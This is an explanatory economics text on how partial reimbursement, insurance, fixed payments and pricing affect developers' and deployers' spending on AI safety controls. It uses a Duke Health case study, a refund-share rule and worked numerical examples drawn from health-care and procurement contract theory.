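# How cost-sharing and partial reimbursement shape safety investment by AI developers and deployers

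## Who pays for AI safety controls, and through what arrangements?

AI developers, and the hospitals, banks and other institutions that use AI, spend money to make accidents rarer and less severe. They test models before release, guard them against theft, monitor them in use and pay staff to check their outputs. Others often share the cost. A government may refund some of the spending through a tax credit. An insurer may pay for some of the damage after an accident, a health plan may pay a flat price for care in which AI played a part, and a supplier may recover the cost of its testing through its fees. Each arrangement changes how much a firm gains by spending another dollar on safety. Some increase that gain and others reduce it. Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades in health care and insurance. For AI, there are a few formal models, a larger number of proposals, and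 little measurement.

In this section, a *developer* is a firm that trains an AI model and supplies it to others. A *deployer* is a firm or institution, such as a hospital or bank, that uses an AI system. A *control* is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from an AI system. A *payer* is a regulator, tax authority, insurer, health plan or business partner that bears part of another party's costs.

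### What developers and deployers spend money on

A developer's controls begin before release. Staff try to provoke dangerous or unwanted behaviour, then collect more data and train the model further to remove what they find. Model security means keeping outsiders from stealing or tampering with the model. The U.S. House bill *The Frontier Act* (2026) lists unauthorised access, modification and exfiltration (copying something out of a system) first among "critical safety incidents". After release, the developer monitors the model for misuse and for faults that testing missed.

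AI safety work is a loosely defined category. In *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a tax credit for eight kinds of safety research. These include protection against attacks and fail-safe mechanisms, but also data privacy and "human-AI collaboration", which might cover a good deal of ordinary product development. Some safety measures also make a system more capable, as Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, so a payer who wants to fund only safety has to decide how much of that work counts.

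Legislators have begun to require some developer controls. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington research institute CSIS, identifies four recurring measures for developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. It also finds that modest bills, which mirror existing industry practice, became law while the most demanding ones stalled. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed a package that would create the first US federal mandate for access to frontier models before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Under a mandate, the developer must carry out the control and also pay for it unless someone else does. Where the law only requires what firms were already doing, subsidizing those measures would probably add little safety.

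Deployers need their own controls because a model that did well in the developer's tests may do worse with local patients, records or work practices. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, a guide for hospitals. They advise a hospital to ask the vendor how it tested a tool and whether it will tune or validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's setting (*local validation*). Once the tool is in use, the hospital should watch for *drift*, a change in performance as the incoming data change or the vendor updates the software. Tools closely tied to decisions about patients need more frequent checks than tools for paperwork. 24x7, a trade publication, reports that the Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification in responsible AI use.

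Stanford needed eight to ten months and 115 hours of staff work to audit two models for fairness and reliability, according to a 2025 KFF Health News report in Scientific American. Since 115 hours is about three weeks of one person's work, the delay may have cost more than the labour. Many hospitals do less. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after installing it in 2024, most of them without continuous drift detection. This figure does not show whether a lack of money kept hospitals from doing more.

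### One deployment: Scout at Duke Health

Scout is a search tool that answers clinicians' questions about a single patient's record and cites a source for every claim. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes its first eleven months at Duke, a hospital group in North Carolina, where 2,635 users ran 80,465 tasks. Duke's innovation institute wrote the application, but it uses OpenAI's language models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so OpenAI is the developer here and Duke is the deployer.

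Duke's controls started with a randomised trial in seven specialties. Clinicians finished their tasks 37.6% faster with Scout, and their accuracy stayed within a preset margin. A security review then ran from January to April 2026. Testers tried to pull data from one patient's record into another's and failed, but they found weaknesses, including audit logs that nobody could verify independently. Duke fixed these before the wider launch.

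In April 2026, clinicians evaluating a task that drafts hospital discharge summaries noticed that the model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The security tests did not check for this kind of error. The output looked plausible, and only people who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. No faulty summary reached a patient's chart. Duke changed the task so that Scout copies medication details word for word and does no dose arithmetic, and later extended the rule to the whole system.

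Other controls continue as long as the tool is in use. Duke logs every run of a saved prompt with its answer and citations, so staff can retest the prompt when the underlying model changes. A prompt for use by a small group must score above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patient cases, and wider use requires more evidence. Nobody outside Duke has validated these thresholds. Of 752 saved prompts, two had completed approval for the whole health system.

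Duke paid for all this itself, with no industry, federal or other external funding. Yeh and colleagues put the fees for running the models at about $131,000, but they counted no other costs. No figure exists for the hours spent by the security reviewers or by the clinicians who found the dosing error. A payer who wanted to refund a quarter of Duke's spending on controls would first have to work out the total.

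### Why a private firm may spend too little

A firm that considers only its own finances compares the cost of a control with the losses the control will prevent for the firm. The *socially efficient level* of spending is the point at which one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm to everyone, inside or outside the firm. A firm has several reasons to spend less than that.

One reason firms may underspend on safety is that outsiders bear some of the harm. A patient whose discharge summary lists the wrong dose may suffer far more than the hospital pays in compensation, and people injured through the misuse of a model may have no contract with its developer. A firm has no financial reason to prevent harm that never leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a lost customer. Even a firm that a court holds fully liable may not have enough money to pay.

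Knowledge about safety creates a different gap. Duke bore the cost of discovering that a language model can misadd doses, and any hospital that reads the paper can now forbid its model from doing dose arithmetic without paying for that discovery. Economists call something a *public good* when everyone can use it and one party's use leaves no less for the others. Blomquist and colleagues argue that AI safety is a public good because companies bear the costs privately and cannot capture all the benefits, so each is tempted to wait for the others' work. ARI's proposed credit would require firms to publish their findings, with exceptions for security. Publication would spread the benefit, but it would also remove any competitive advantage the finding gave the firm that paid for it.

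Developers may also neglect safety work because they are under pressure to release first. ARI points to OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20% of its computing power to a new safety team and disbanded the team less than a year later. In 2024 the company reportedly rushed its safety evaluation of GPT-4o to keep a market lead. These episodes are decent evidence that commercial pressure can push safety work aside, but they come from one company, and ARI chose them to support its own proposal. They also don't measure how far spending fell below the efficient level. Whether a subsidy would still help when several firms are racing is a separate question.

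Firms still have reasons to spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single developer that sells access to several competing deployers, who lose money when the AI misbehaves. In the model, competition generally drives deployers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The developer may spend less than that level because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. The main results leave out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so even spending above the profit-maximising level could still be too low for the public. The model also covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

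### When the payer cannot watch

If firms spend too little on safety, an outsider can offer to pay part of the cost, but the outsider rarely sees what it is paying for. Economists study this problem with a *principal-agent model*, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) whose costs or effort it cannot fully observe. For example, a tax authority that refunds spending on safety research is a principal, and the developer that claims the refund is its agent.

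One result is *moral hazard*, in which a party takes less care when someone else bears part of the loss and cannot observe that care. Suppose a hospital buys insurance against claims over AI errors and then lets its doctors skip their second look at the AI's drafts. Claims rise, but the insurer doesn't see the skipped reviews. If it did, it would charge the hospital a higher premium for them.

In health economics, *Incentives in Healthcare Payment Systems* (Ma and Mak, 2019) describes an insurer that cannot fully control the quality and cost choices of the hospital or doctor it pays. If the insurer reimburses the full cost of treatment, the hospital has no reason to economise. If it pays a fixed price, the hospital keeps every dollar it saves, but may turn away expensive patients or give them worse care. A fixed price plus a share of the cost can do better than either alone. Studies of US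 Medicare, which moved hospitals to fixed prices in 1983, found that hospital stays were about 25% longer on average under cost reimbursement, while the effect on average quality was ambiguous.

In the simplest version of Ma and Mak's model, a fixed price per patient can produce good quality because better care attracts more patients, and the hospital is paid the price for each one. Patients notice a long wait or a rude doctor, but they can hardly tell whether the hospital checks its AI for drift, so this reward is likely to be weak for AI controls.

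### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

"Cost-sharing" covers several different arrangements. The table separates them by who pays, what triggers payment and how the payment affects the firm's incentive to spend on safety.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What triggers payment | Which incentive it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunding part of the cost of controls (grant, tax credit) | A government or other funder | Spending on controls that qualify | Lowers the price of safety: a dollar of controls costs the firm less than a dollar |
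| Covering part of the losses (insurance, indemnity, liability cap) | An insurer, or a supplier that has promised an indemnity; under a liability cap, the injured party goes without | An accident and the claim that follows | Lowers the price of accidents: the firm saves less by preventing one, unless the terms of cover depend on its controls |
| Paying a fixed sum whatever the firm spends | A health plan or other customer | Delivery of the service | Leaves the full cost of each control with the firm and rewards every saving, including savings on safety |
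| Passing costs through prices | The deployer, through the developer's fee, and perhaps the deployer's own customers | A sale, a subscription or use of the model | Rewards the developer for a control only as far as a safer model earns higher fees or more sales |

In a hypothetical case, a hospital is considering a monitoring programme that costs $100,000 a year. The programme would cut the hospital's expected accident losses by $80,000 and prevent a further $50,000 of harm to patients, who would never be compensated for it. The programme is worth having because it would prevent $130,000 of harm for $100,000. But the hospital turns it down because it considers only its own $80,000 in savings.

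If a government refunds a quarter of the cost, the hospital pays $75,000 to save $80,000 and goes ahead. If instead an insurer covers half the hospital's accident losses for a flat premium, monitoring saves the hospital only $40,000, and the shortfall grows from $20,000 to $60,000. Both payers take over part of the hospital's costs, but the refund encourages monitoring by lowering its price, while the insurance discourages it by reducing what the hospital loses from accidents. The insurer could offset some or all of this effect by cutting the premium for hospitals with monitoring. A fixed payment per patient doesn't change the calculation, because the programme still costs $100,000 and saves $80,000.

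Most proposals for AI aim to make safety cheaper. ARI's proposed credit would return 25% of qualifying spending to developers that spend more than in the previous year and keep a public policy on how they manage risk. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes combining a research credit with incentives for consumers to buy secure products, and taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues that tax credits and preferences in government purchasing can advance politically where mandates meet organised resistance, because they impose no compliance costs. None of these schemes exists yet, so claims about their effects are forecasts. Even in theory, the right size of refund depends on how much of the harm falls on people other than the firm.

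Customers can fund safety work through the prices they pay developers, without government involvement. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot might give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would hurt the agency's reputation. Each agency can train the model further on its own data, or it can pay the developer to do more safety training, which benefits every agency. Together, the agencies might be willing to pay for more of this training. But each one negotiates its own fee, and in Tsoy's model the combined fees do not fully pay the developer for its work.

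How a control is paid for can depend on the contract. The Joint Commission and CHAI note that monitoring may come from a hospital's own staff, an outside firm or tools built into the vendor's product, and they advise hospitals to settle who is responsible when they buy. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, told the health-care journalist Vaidya that its current sepsis model has built-in features for adapting it to each site. A hospital that relies on such features pays for part of its local validation through the price of the software, possibly without a separate charge. If its own analysts do the same work, the hospital pays for it from its own budget. A grant could reimburse that cost, but a fixed payment from a health plan would not.

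## When does refunding part of the cost still leave a firm spending too little?

Most proposals to subsidise AI safety, including ARI's 25% tax credit, would refund a fraction of what a firm spends on controls. In a simple model, the firm still spends too little only if the refunded fraction is smaller than the share of accident harm that falls on other people. A firm that bears most of the harm itself therefore needs a small refund or none.

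The model assumes that the firm has no insurance, and that the payer sees everything the firm spends and knows that all of it goes to real controls. In practice, firms can skimp on effort or relabel ordinary spending as safety spending, which the next section covers.

### The firm's rule and the efficient rule

A firm spends x dollars on controls. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident does total harm H, counting everyone it hurts. The firm itself bears a fraction φ of that harm, through compensation, fines, lost customers and damage to its own business. This fraction is the *borne share of harm*. The payer refunds a fraction s of the spending, the *reimbursement share*. The firm's expected bill is then

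(1 − s)x + p(x)φH.

After the refund, another dollar of controls costs the firm 1 − s. It lowers the chance of an accident by −p′(x), where p′(x) is the slope of p (a negative number, hence the minus sign), so it saves the firm −p′(x)φH. The firm keeps adding controls until the saving has shrunk to the cost:

−p′(x)φH = 1 − s.

Society's bill is x + p(x)H. The refund does not appear in it, because a refund moves money from the payer to the firm without using any up. (Taxes complicate this, as shown below.) Spending reaches the socially efficient level when one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of harm:

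−p′(x)H = 1.

Dividing the firm's rule by φ makes the two comparable. The firm stops at the point where another dollar would still prevent (1 − s)/φ dollars of harm. If it bears 30% of the harm and gets no refund, it stops while the next dollar would prevent $3.33 of harm. With a 50% refund it goes further and stops at $1.67. It stops at exactly $1, the efficient point, when

s = 1 − φ.

The firm spends too little if the refund is smaller and too much if it is larger, in which case its last dollars each prevent less than a dollar of harm.

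Partial reimbursement raises spending, so it does not cause under-investment. The shortfall that remains comes from harm the firm does not bear. A firm that bears all of the harm needs no refund, and one that bears 90% needs a refund of only 10%. A 50% refund would push the second firm well past the efficient level.

The rule can also be shown without calculus. When s = 1 − φ, the firm pays a fraction φ of both the cost of its controls and the harm, so its total cost is φ times society's. The same choice of controls therefore minimizes both totals. Ma and Mak state the general idea for health care as an "internalization principle", which says that a payment system is efficient if and only if it makes the provider take on the social benefits and costs of its choices. Here the firm takes on the same share of both.

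This version covers controls that a firm must buy whole or not at all. The hospital in the earlier example would have borne $80,000 of the $130,000 of harm that monitoring prevented, so φ was about 0.62 and the rule gives a refund of about 38%. A refund of just over 20% was enough for that programme because it was well worth its price. With a 38% refund, the hospital would buy every programme that prevents more harm than it costs and turn down the rest, as long as it would bear the same share of the harm in each case.

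To set s = 1 − φ, a payer needs to know φ but not how well each control works. Even within a single firm, φ may differ by type of harm. A hospital might pay for most of the damage from a data breach but little of the harm from a missed diagnosis. One refund rate would then be too high for some controls and too low for others.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of an accident if it spends nothing on controls, and spending x million dollars lowers that chance to p(x) = 0.10·e^(−x/10). Each additional $7 million or so then halves the risk. An accident would do $1,000 million of harm, and the firm would bear 30% of it. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, not estimates for any AI firm.

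With these numbers the firm's rule becomes 3·e^(−x/10) = 1 − s, so it spends x = 10·ln(3/(1 − s)).

| Refund share (s) | Firm's spending ($ million) | Chance of an accident | Refund paid ($ million) | Spending plus expected harm to everyone ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.99 | 3.3% | 0 | 44.3 |
| 0.5 | 17.92 | 1.7% | 9.0 | 34.6 |
| 0.7 (efficient) | 23.03 | 1.0% | 16.1 | 33.0 |
| 0.9 | 34.01 | 0.33% | 30.6 | 37.3 |

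The 50% refund leaves the firm about $5 million short of the efficient level, but it achieves most of the possible gain. The firm spends $6.9 million more than it would without a refund, and this prevents $16.7 million of expected harm. Raising the refund from 70% to 90% makes accidents rarer, but the extra $11 million of controls prevents only $6.7 million of harm.

Even at the efficient level of safety spending, a 1% chance of a billion-dollar accident remains, so an accident does not prove that a firm spent too little.

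ARI's 25% rate would raise this firm's spending to $13.9 million. Under the rule, 25% is enough only for a firm that bears at least three quarters of the harm. A small refund may do nothing if a firm bears little of the harm. If this firm bore only 8%, its first dollar of controls would save it 80 cents, so it would buy none. A refund below 20% wouldn't change that, and a 25% refund would raise its spending to just $0.6 million.

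### Earlier models of security and hospital care

Without a refund, the firm follows the spending rule that Gordon and Loeb (2002) derived for computer security in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Counting only its own losses, a firm multiplies the loss from a breach of its information by the chance of an attack and the chance that the attack succeeds. It then spends on security until another dollar reduces this expected loss by exactly a dollar.

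Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for two broad families of risk curve, a firm should never spend more than about 37% (1/e) of the loss it would expect with no added security. This limit also holds for the curve in the worked example, where the firm's own expected loss is $30 million and it spends $10.99 million, or 36.6% of that loss, without a refund. So a firm can stay within the limit and spend what is best for itself, yet leave the chance of an accident at more than three times the efficient level.

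They also exclude catastrophic losses, because they assume the firm cares only about the average outcome, and few decision-makers treat a ruinous loss that way. The worked example has the same restriction, so it suits a costly but survivable accident better than a disaster.

Some evidence suggests that firms ignore other people's losses when deciding how much to spend. In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues interviewed senior executives and found that they gave little or no weight to harm outside the firm. In a survey by Gordon and colleagues, executives picked cost sharing, direct grants and tax incentives as the government measures most likely to make them spend more. That fits the model, but the executives were describing how they would use money their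 own firms might receive, and the survey didn't measure what firms did after receiving it.

The refund rule has a close relative in health economics. Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, studied the US Medicare programme's switch to paying hospitals a fixed sum per patient. In their model a doctor decides how much hospital treatment a patient gets and weighs the patient's benefit against the hospital's profit. The doctor counts a dollar of patient benefit as worth a dollars of profit. If the payer adds a refund of a fraction r of the cost to the fixed sum, the doctor orders treatment up to the point where

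a·b(q) = (1 − r)c,

where b(q) is the benefit of one more unit of treatment and c is its cost. Treatment is efficient when b(q) = c, so the best refund is r = 1 − a. This is s = 1 − φ with the doctor's concern for the patient in place of the firm's share of the harm. A doctor who values both sides equally (a = 1) needs no refund. Ellis and McGuire thought it more likely that doctors give too much weight to the hospital's finances, so that a fixed sum alone would produce too little care.

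Full reimbursement also fails in their model, because treatment then costs the hospital nothing and the doctor continues until more would not help the patient at all. In the worked example, the firm would never stop adding controls, because each one lowers the risk a little and the firm pays for none of them.

Hospitals seem to respond to who bears the cost of extra treatment. Ellis and McGuire cite a Seattle health plan that received a fixed sum per member. Its members had about 40% fewer hospital admissions than fully insured patients whose doctors charged for each service. Such a plan also manages care in other ways, so payment may not explain the whole gap.

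In *Reimbursing Health Plans and Health Providers*, Newhouse (1996) also favours mixed payment, partly because a fixed sum rewards a provider for avoiding expensive patients. An AI deployer on a fixed payment might likewise avoid the patients or tasks that need the most checking.

### Why a payer may stop short

The analysis so far leaves out the cost to society of funding the refund. Governments raise money through taxes, and most taxes discourage some work or investment, so raising a dollar costs the economy more than a dollar. *The Welfare Cost of Distortions in the United States Tax System* (Ballard, Shoven and Whalley, 1982) puts the extra cost of another dollar of US revenue at 34 to 48 cents. Economists conventionally assume 30 cents, or 50 if they are pessimistic, according to *Welfare Analysis Meets Causal Inference* (Finkelstein and Hendren, 2020).

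With an extra cost of 30 cents per dollar refunded, the government should choose s to minimise

x + p(x)H + 0.3sx.

Substituting the firm's response, x = 10·ln(3/(1 − s)), and setting the derivative to zero gives

13/(1 − s) + 3·ln(3/(1 − s)) = 36.33.

The solution is a refund of about 57%. The firm then spends about $19.5 million, and the chance of an accident is 1.4%.

The refund stops at 57% because a higher rate would apply to every dollar, including those the firm would have spent anyway. Raising it to 70% would add $3.5 million of spending on controls and prevent $4.2 million of expected harm, a net gain of $0.7 million. But the refund bill would grow by $4.9 million, and raising that money would cost the economy an extra $1.5 million. Even at 57%, the government pays out $11.2 million to get $8.5 million of *additionality*, which is spending that would not have happened without the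 subsidy.

With a 57% refund, the firm still spends too little by the efficient rule, but closing the gap would cost more than it is worth. A 50% refund is only about $0.2 million worse than the best one, and Ballard and colleagues' range of 34 to 48 cents would put the best share between roughly 56% and 50%. But a 90% refund leaves society about $2 million worse off than no refund, once the cost of taxation is included.

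Finkelstein and Hendren object to the conventional 30 cents as a "smudge factor". They would instead divide a policy's benefits by its net cost to the government and compare that ratio with the ratios for other uses of the money. The firm gains a dollar for each dollar refunded on spending it would have done anyway. It gains almost nothing from a control that the refund only just persuades it to buy, so the benefit goes to the people the control protects.

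In the worked example, the first small refund produces about $3.10 of benefits for each public dollar. The figure falls to $1.30 at a 57% refund and to exactly $1 at 70%. A government that could get $2 of benefits per dollar elsewhere should therefore stop well before 57%. The source of the money also matters. Johansson and Kriström (2025), in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds*, point out that some taxes, such as those on greenhouse gas emissions, exist to reduce a harm. Funding the refund with such a tax could lower its true cost.

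A private payer has a stronger reason to limit refunds, because it counts each refunded dollar as a loss. Suppose a business partner would bear the whole $700 million of harm that the firm escapes. If the partner can only offer a refund, its best refund rate is about 41%, which brings the firm's spending to $16.3 million. A partner that would bear only $200 million would refund nothing, because its first refunds would go mostly to controls the firm was already buying and would cost the partner more than they saved it.

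Governments can also satisfy the rule by raising φ, the share of the harm that the firm bears. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, published by the Bank of Canada, models firms that spend too little protecting themselves and their clients from cyber attacks. In that model, a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of investment or by making firms bear more of their clients' losses. In the worked example, a firm that bore all the harm would spend the efficient $23 million with no refund and no tax money. A firm that bore only half would need a 50% refund to spend that much. But once a firm's liability exceeds its assets, adding more has no effect.

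### Ceilings and fixed payments

A payer with a limited budget may refund spending only up to a ceiling, which doesn't raise spending if the firm already planned to exceed that ceiling. Suppose the government refunds 70% of the first $8 million a firm spends on safety controls, and the firm was going to spend $10.99 million anyway. The firm collects $5.6 million, but the next dollar of controls still costs it a full dollar, so it spends the same as before.

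With a ceiling of $15 million, the firm spends exactly $15 million. Just below the ceiling, another dollar of controls costs the firm 30 cents and saves it 67 cents, but above the ceiling the firm pays the full dollar. The chance of an accident falls to 2.2%, and the refund costs $10.5 million. The 70% rate would have its full effect only with a ceiling of $23 million or more.

A little evidence on reimbursement ceilings comes from health care. Ellis and McGuire cite a study of inpatient mental health treatment under Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. It found that hospitals responded strongly to limits on what the programme would cover. The study concerned the amount of treatment, not safety spending.

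If the government can tell what the firm would have spent anyway, refunding only the spending above that floor works better than putting a ceiling on the refund. Refunding 70% of spending above $10 million gives the firm the same incentive to reach $23 million as refunding 70% of the full amount, but it costs the government $9.1 million instead of $16.1 million.

A fixed payment lowers the firm's costs by the same amount at every level of x, so it doesn't change the level the firm chooses, as in Ellis and McGuire's model. A firm that has already bought every control that is worth the cost to it will keep the money.

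Fixed payments can still help divide the cost between the payer and the firm. Ellis and McGuire note that a payer can keep its total payment unchanged by lowering the fixed sum as it raises the refund. A health plan or government agency that buys an AI service could, for example, refund 70% of the cost of controls and pay a lower basic price. In the worked example, it could cut the price by up to $11 million, recovering about two thirds of the refund, without leaving the firm worse off than with no refund.

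They can also raise spending when something other than the price of the next dollar holds the firm back, such as a large one-off cost. Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm already has some security staff and equipment, and acknowledge that a high enough fixed cost would stop investment altogether. Suppose the firm in the example must first build a $12 million monitoring system before any other control works. Controls would lower its bill by at most $9 million, so it builds nothing and faces a 10% chance of an accident. A $4 million grant, payable only if the firm builds the system, would make building it worthwhile. The firm would then also spend its usual $10.99 million on other controls, and the expected harm to everyone would fall by $67 million.

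A firm may also spend too little because it is short of cash. If it can find only $6 million for controls and cannot borrow, it stops there even though another dollar would save it $1.65. An unconditional payment of $3 million could then go entirely into controls and cut the chance of an accident from 5.5% to 4.1%. The firm needs the money up front, so a tax credit paid after the end of the year may come too late. The firm may also have other investments that would earn more than safety controls.

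Some firms give their security staff a fixed budget, and a refund may not make these firms more secure. Gordon and colleagues show that if the budget does not change and the firm already divides it well, an incentive that favours some security measures over others makes the firm less secure. For example, an AI developer with a fixed safety budget might respond to a refund for testing by testing more and monitoring less.

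## What goes wrong when the payer cannot see what it is paying for?

The refund rule s = 1 − φ works only if the payer can see what a firm spends and what the money buys. A tax authority that receives a claim for $10 million of safety testing, for example, cannot easily tell whether the developer could have done the same testing for $6 million, whether the testers worked carefully, or whether the work was really product development. The developer knows these things and can use that knowledge to collect money without making its AI safer.

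### When only the firm knows how hard the job is

Suppose a government pays a developer to build a monitoring system to a fixed standard. The developer knows how hard the job is and can lower the bill by managing the work well. The government sees only the bill, so it can't tell whether a high one means the job was hard or the developer ran it badly.

Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, studied this problem for a regulator that sees a firm's cost but not its efficiency or its effort to save money. A fixed price rewards saving, but it must be high enough for an inefficient firm to accept, so an efficient firm makes a large profit. Full reimbursement removes that profit, but it also removes the reward for saving.

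Their solution is a *menu of contracts*, each combining a lump sum with a refund of a share of the cost. An efficient firm picks a contract close to a fixed price because it expects to keep what it saves, while an inefficient firm picks one with a larger refund. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) called this work an important contribution to the theory of regulation.

Chu and Sappington's *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts* has a version that is easy to calculate. The supplier's *innate cost*, n, is what the job would cost without any effort to economise. The supplier can cut this cost by y, to n − y, through effort that it values at y²/(4m). The best cut is y = 2m, which takes effort valued at m and leaves a net saving of m.

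Suppose the monitoring system's innate cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10 million and $20 million, and m is $2.5 million. A fully motivated developer would then cut its costs by $5 million through effort worth $2.5 million.

| What the government offers | Average payment ($ million) | Share of the best menu's saving over full reimbursement |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed price that every developer would accept | 17.50 | Negative |
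| Full reimbursement | 15.00 | 0% |
| A choice between $10 million fixed and full reimbursement | 14.69 | 75% |
| A choice between $7.78 million plus a third of the cost, and full reimbursement | 14.63 | 89% |
| The best possible menu | 14.58 | 100% |

Under the best menu, a developer with an innate cost of $10 million gets a fixed price and makes the full $5 million cut. One with an innate cost of $12.5 million picks a 50% refund and cuts $2.5 million. If the innate cost is $15 million or more, the government refunds everything. The government accepts less effort on hard jobs because any reward large enough to motivate a developer with a hard job would also go to developers with easy ones.

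*Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation* (Rogerson, 2003) showed that offering a choice between a fixed price and full reimbursement achieves at least three quarters of the best menu's saving when all innate costs are equally likely. Chu and Sappington found that this pair does much worse when the range of costs is wide and high costs are far more likely than low ones. In one of their cases, where the innate cost falls in the upper half of the range about 94% of the time, the pair achieves less than 20% of the best menu's saving. Replacing the fixed price with a lump sum plus partial reimbursement raises that share to more than 80%, and the revised pair achieves at least 73% in every case they analyse. New kinds of AI safety work may resemble their difficult case, since payers have little experience of what it costs and few jobs may turn out cheap.

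Other work also favours simple contracts. Garrett showed that Rogerson's pair minimises the worst-case expected payment when a payer is unsure how firms weigh effort against money. *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation of Distributed Energy* (Brown and Sappington, 2018) found that electricity regulators typically gain very little by offering utilities a choice of cost-sharing policies instead of a single one. In the monitoring example, even the best menu saves only $0.42 million on an average bill of $15 million. A government that knew each developer's innate cost would save $2.5 million every time, so better information about costs would be worth far more than a more elaborate contract.

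The share of the cost that the payer refunds determines how the two sides split the risk of an unlucky overrun. Martin Weitzman called this share the *sharing ratio* in his 1980 study of incentive contracts. A high ratio protects the firm from bad luck but weakens its reason to control costs. Suppose the government knows the innate cost, but luck can still push the bill up or down. Suppose also that the developer dislikes bearing all of that risk as much as losing r million dollars for certain. In a standard model, where the burden of risk grows with the square of the share the developer bears, the best sharing ratio is r/(r + m). This is zero if the developer does not mind risk and one half if r and m are both 2.5.

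A higher refund was useful in the previous section because it made the firm buy more controls. When the size of the job is fixed, a higher refund only makes the firm less careful with money. A payer that sets a single rate for safety spending gets both effects.

### Skimping and padding

These contracts assume that the payer gets a system of the agreed standard. When the payer cannot check this, the easiest way to cut costs may be to do less work. A developer paid a fixed price to test a model keeps whatever it saves by trying fewer attacks, and its report may look much the same.

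There is some evidence that hospitals skimp, though Ma and Mak call it sparse. They cite a comparison of US state Medicaid programmes that found fixed payment lengthened hospital stays for healthier patients and shortened them for sicker ones.

With full reimbursement, the danger is *cost padding*, which means adding unnecessary expenses to a bill that someone else will pay. *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies* (Bougheas and Worrall, 2001) models a regulator that sees a firm's total cost but cannot separate the true cost from the padding. The firm benefits from each padded dollar, for example through higher salaries or better equipment, but by less than a dollar. On these assumptions, a firm that recovers a share s of its spending will pad until another dollar of padding is worth only 1 − s to it. Without reimbursement, it doesn't pad at all. With 50% reimbursement, it buys anything worth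 more than 50 cents to it per dollar spent, and with full reimbursement it buys anything it values at all.

Bougheas and Worrall find that the best contract still allows some padding. A fixed price would remove it, but would give efficient firms too much profit. If a payer knowingly sets terms that allow some padding, a padded bill does not by itself prove that the firm broke the contract.

Padding may be common but small. Bougheas and Worrall cite a 1984 audit in which the US Defense Department's inspector general found that contractors had inflated charges for spare parts and tools in over a third of cases, by a total of about 6% of the equipment's value. They also note that much of the price of the Pentagon's $436 hammer was overhead and extra labour added under its own accounting rules. Safety teams at AI developers share offices, managers and computers with product teams, so their reported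 cost would also depend on how the rules allocate these shared costs.

A partial refund reduces both problems without eliminating them. At s = 0.5, the developer still keeps half of each dollar it saves by skimping and recovers half of each dollar it pads. Contracts that refund costs are also easier to adapt when nobody can describe the work in advance. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, show that buyers prefer them to fixed prices for complex projects, because changing a fixed-price contract halfway through requires costly renegotiation. Safety testing often uncovers unexpected faults, so a fixed price agreed at the start may cover the wrong work.

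### When full reimbursement does as well as a fixed price

*Information disclosure and the equivalence of prospective payment and cost reimbursement* (Ma and Mak, 2015) describes conditions under which full reimbursement can achieve efficient quality and cost, as a well-chosen fixed price can. The insurer must be able to observe the quality and cost of care, but does not need to observe the effort behind them. Patients cannot judge quality themselves, so they rely on what the insurer publishes, and more of them come when they believe quality is high. The insurer refunds the hospital's cost per patient and adds a margin, so the hospital wants more patients.

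The insurer does not publish quality itself. It publishes a *value index* that mixes quality with cost savings:

index = w × quality + (1 − w) × (cost ceiling − cost),

where w is a weight between zero and one. Suppose quality is 10, cost is 10, the ceiling is 20 and w is one half, so the index is 10. If the hospital cuts its cost to 8, the index rises to 11. Patients who still expect a cost of 10 infer that quality has risen to 12, and more of them come. So the hospital gains from economising even though the insurer refunds every dollar of its costs.

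In equilibrium, patients know how much the hospital economises, so they judge its quality correctly. The hospital still has to keep its costs down, because otherwise the index would fall and patients would think its quality had dropped. With the right weight and margin, the insurer gets the efficient levels of quality and cost control. Reimbursement then has an advantage over a fixed price, because the hospital has no reason to turn away expensive patients.

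The scheme breaks down if the hospital can prove its quality directly to patients, because it no longer needs a good index. Ma and Mak think this is unlikely in health care. AI developers do publish results of their own safety tests, though, and customers who trusted those results might ignore an index. Measuring quality would be an even harder problem for the payer. It could sample a chatbot's answers for everyday errors, but the sample would reveal little about the chance of a rare disaster.

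### Paying for controls that leave a paper trail

A payer that cannot judge quality will probably pay for *verifiable controls*, those whose existence and cost an outsider can check well enough to pay for them. An outside audit, for example, comes with a report and an invoice. But an engineer's careful judgement about a strange test result may leave no record, and the same is true of close reading like that of the Duke clinicians who caught the dosing error. A developer that delays a release to investigate a problem mainly loses revenue, which a tax credit for research spending does not refund.

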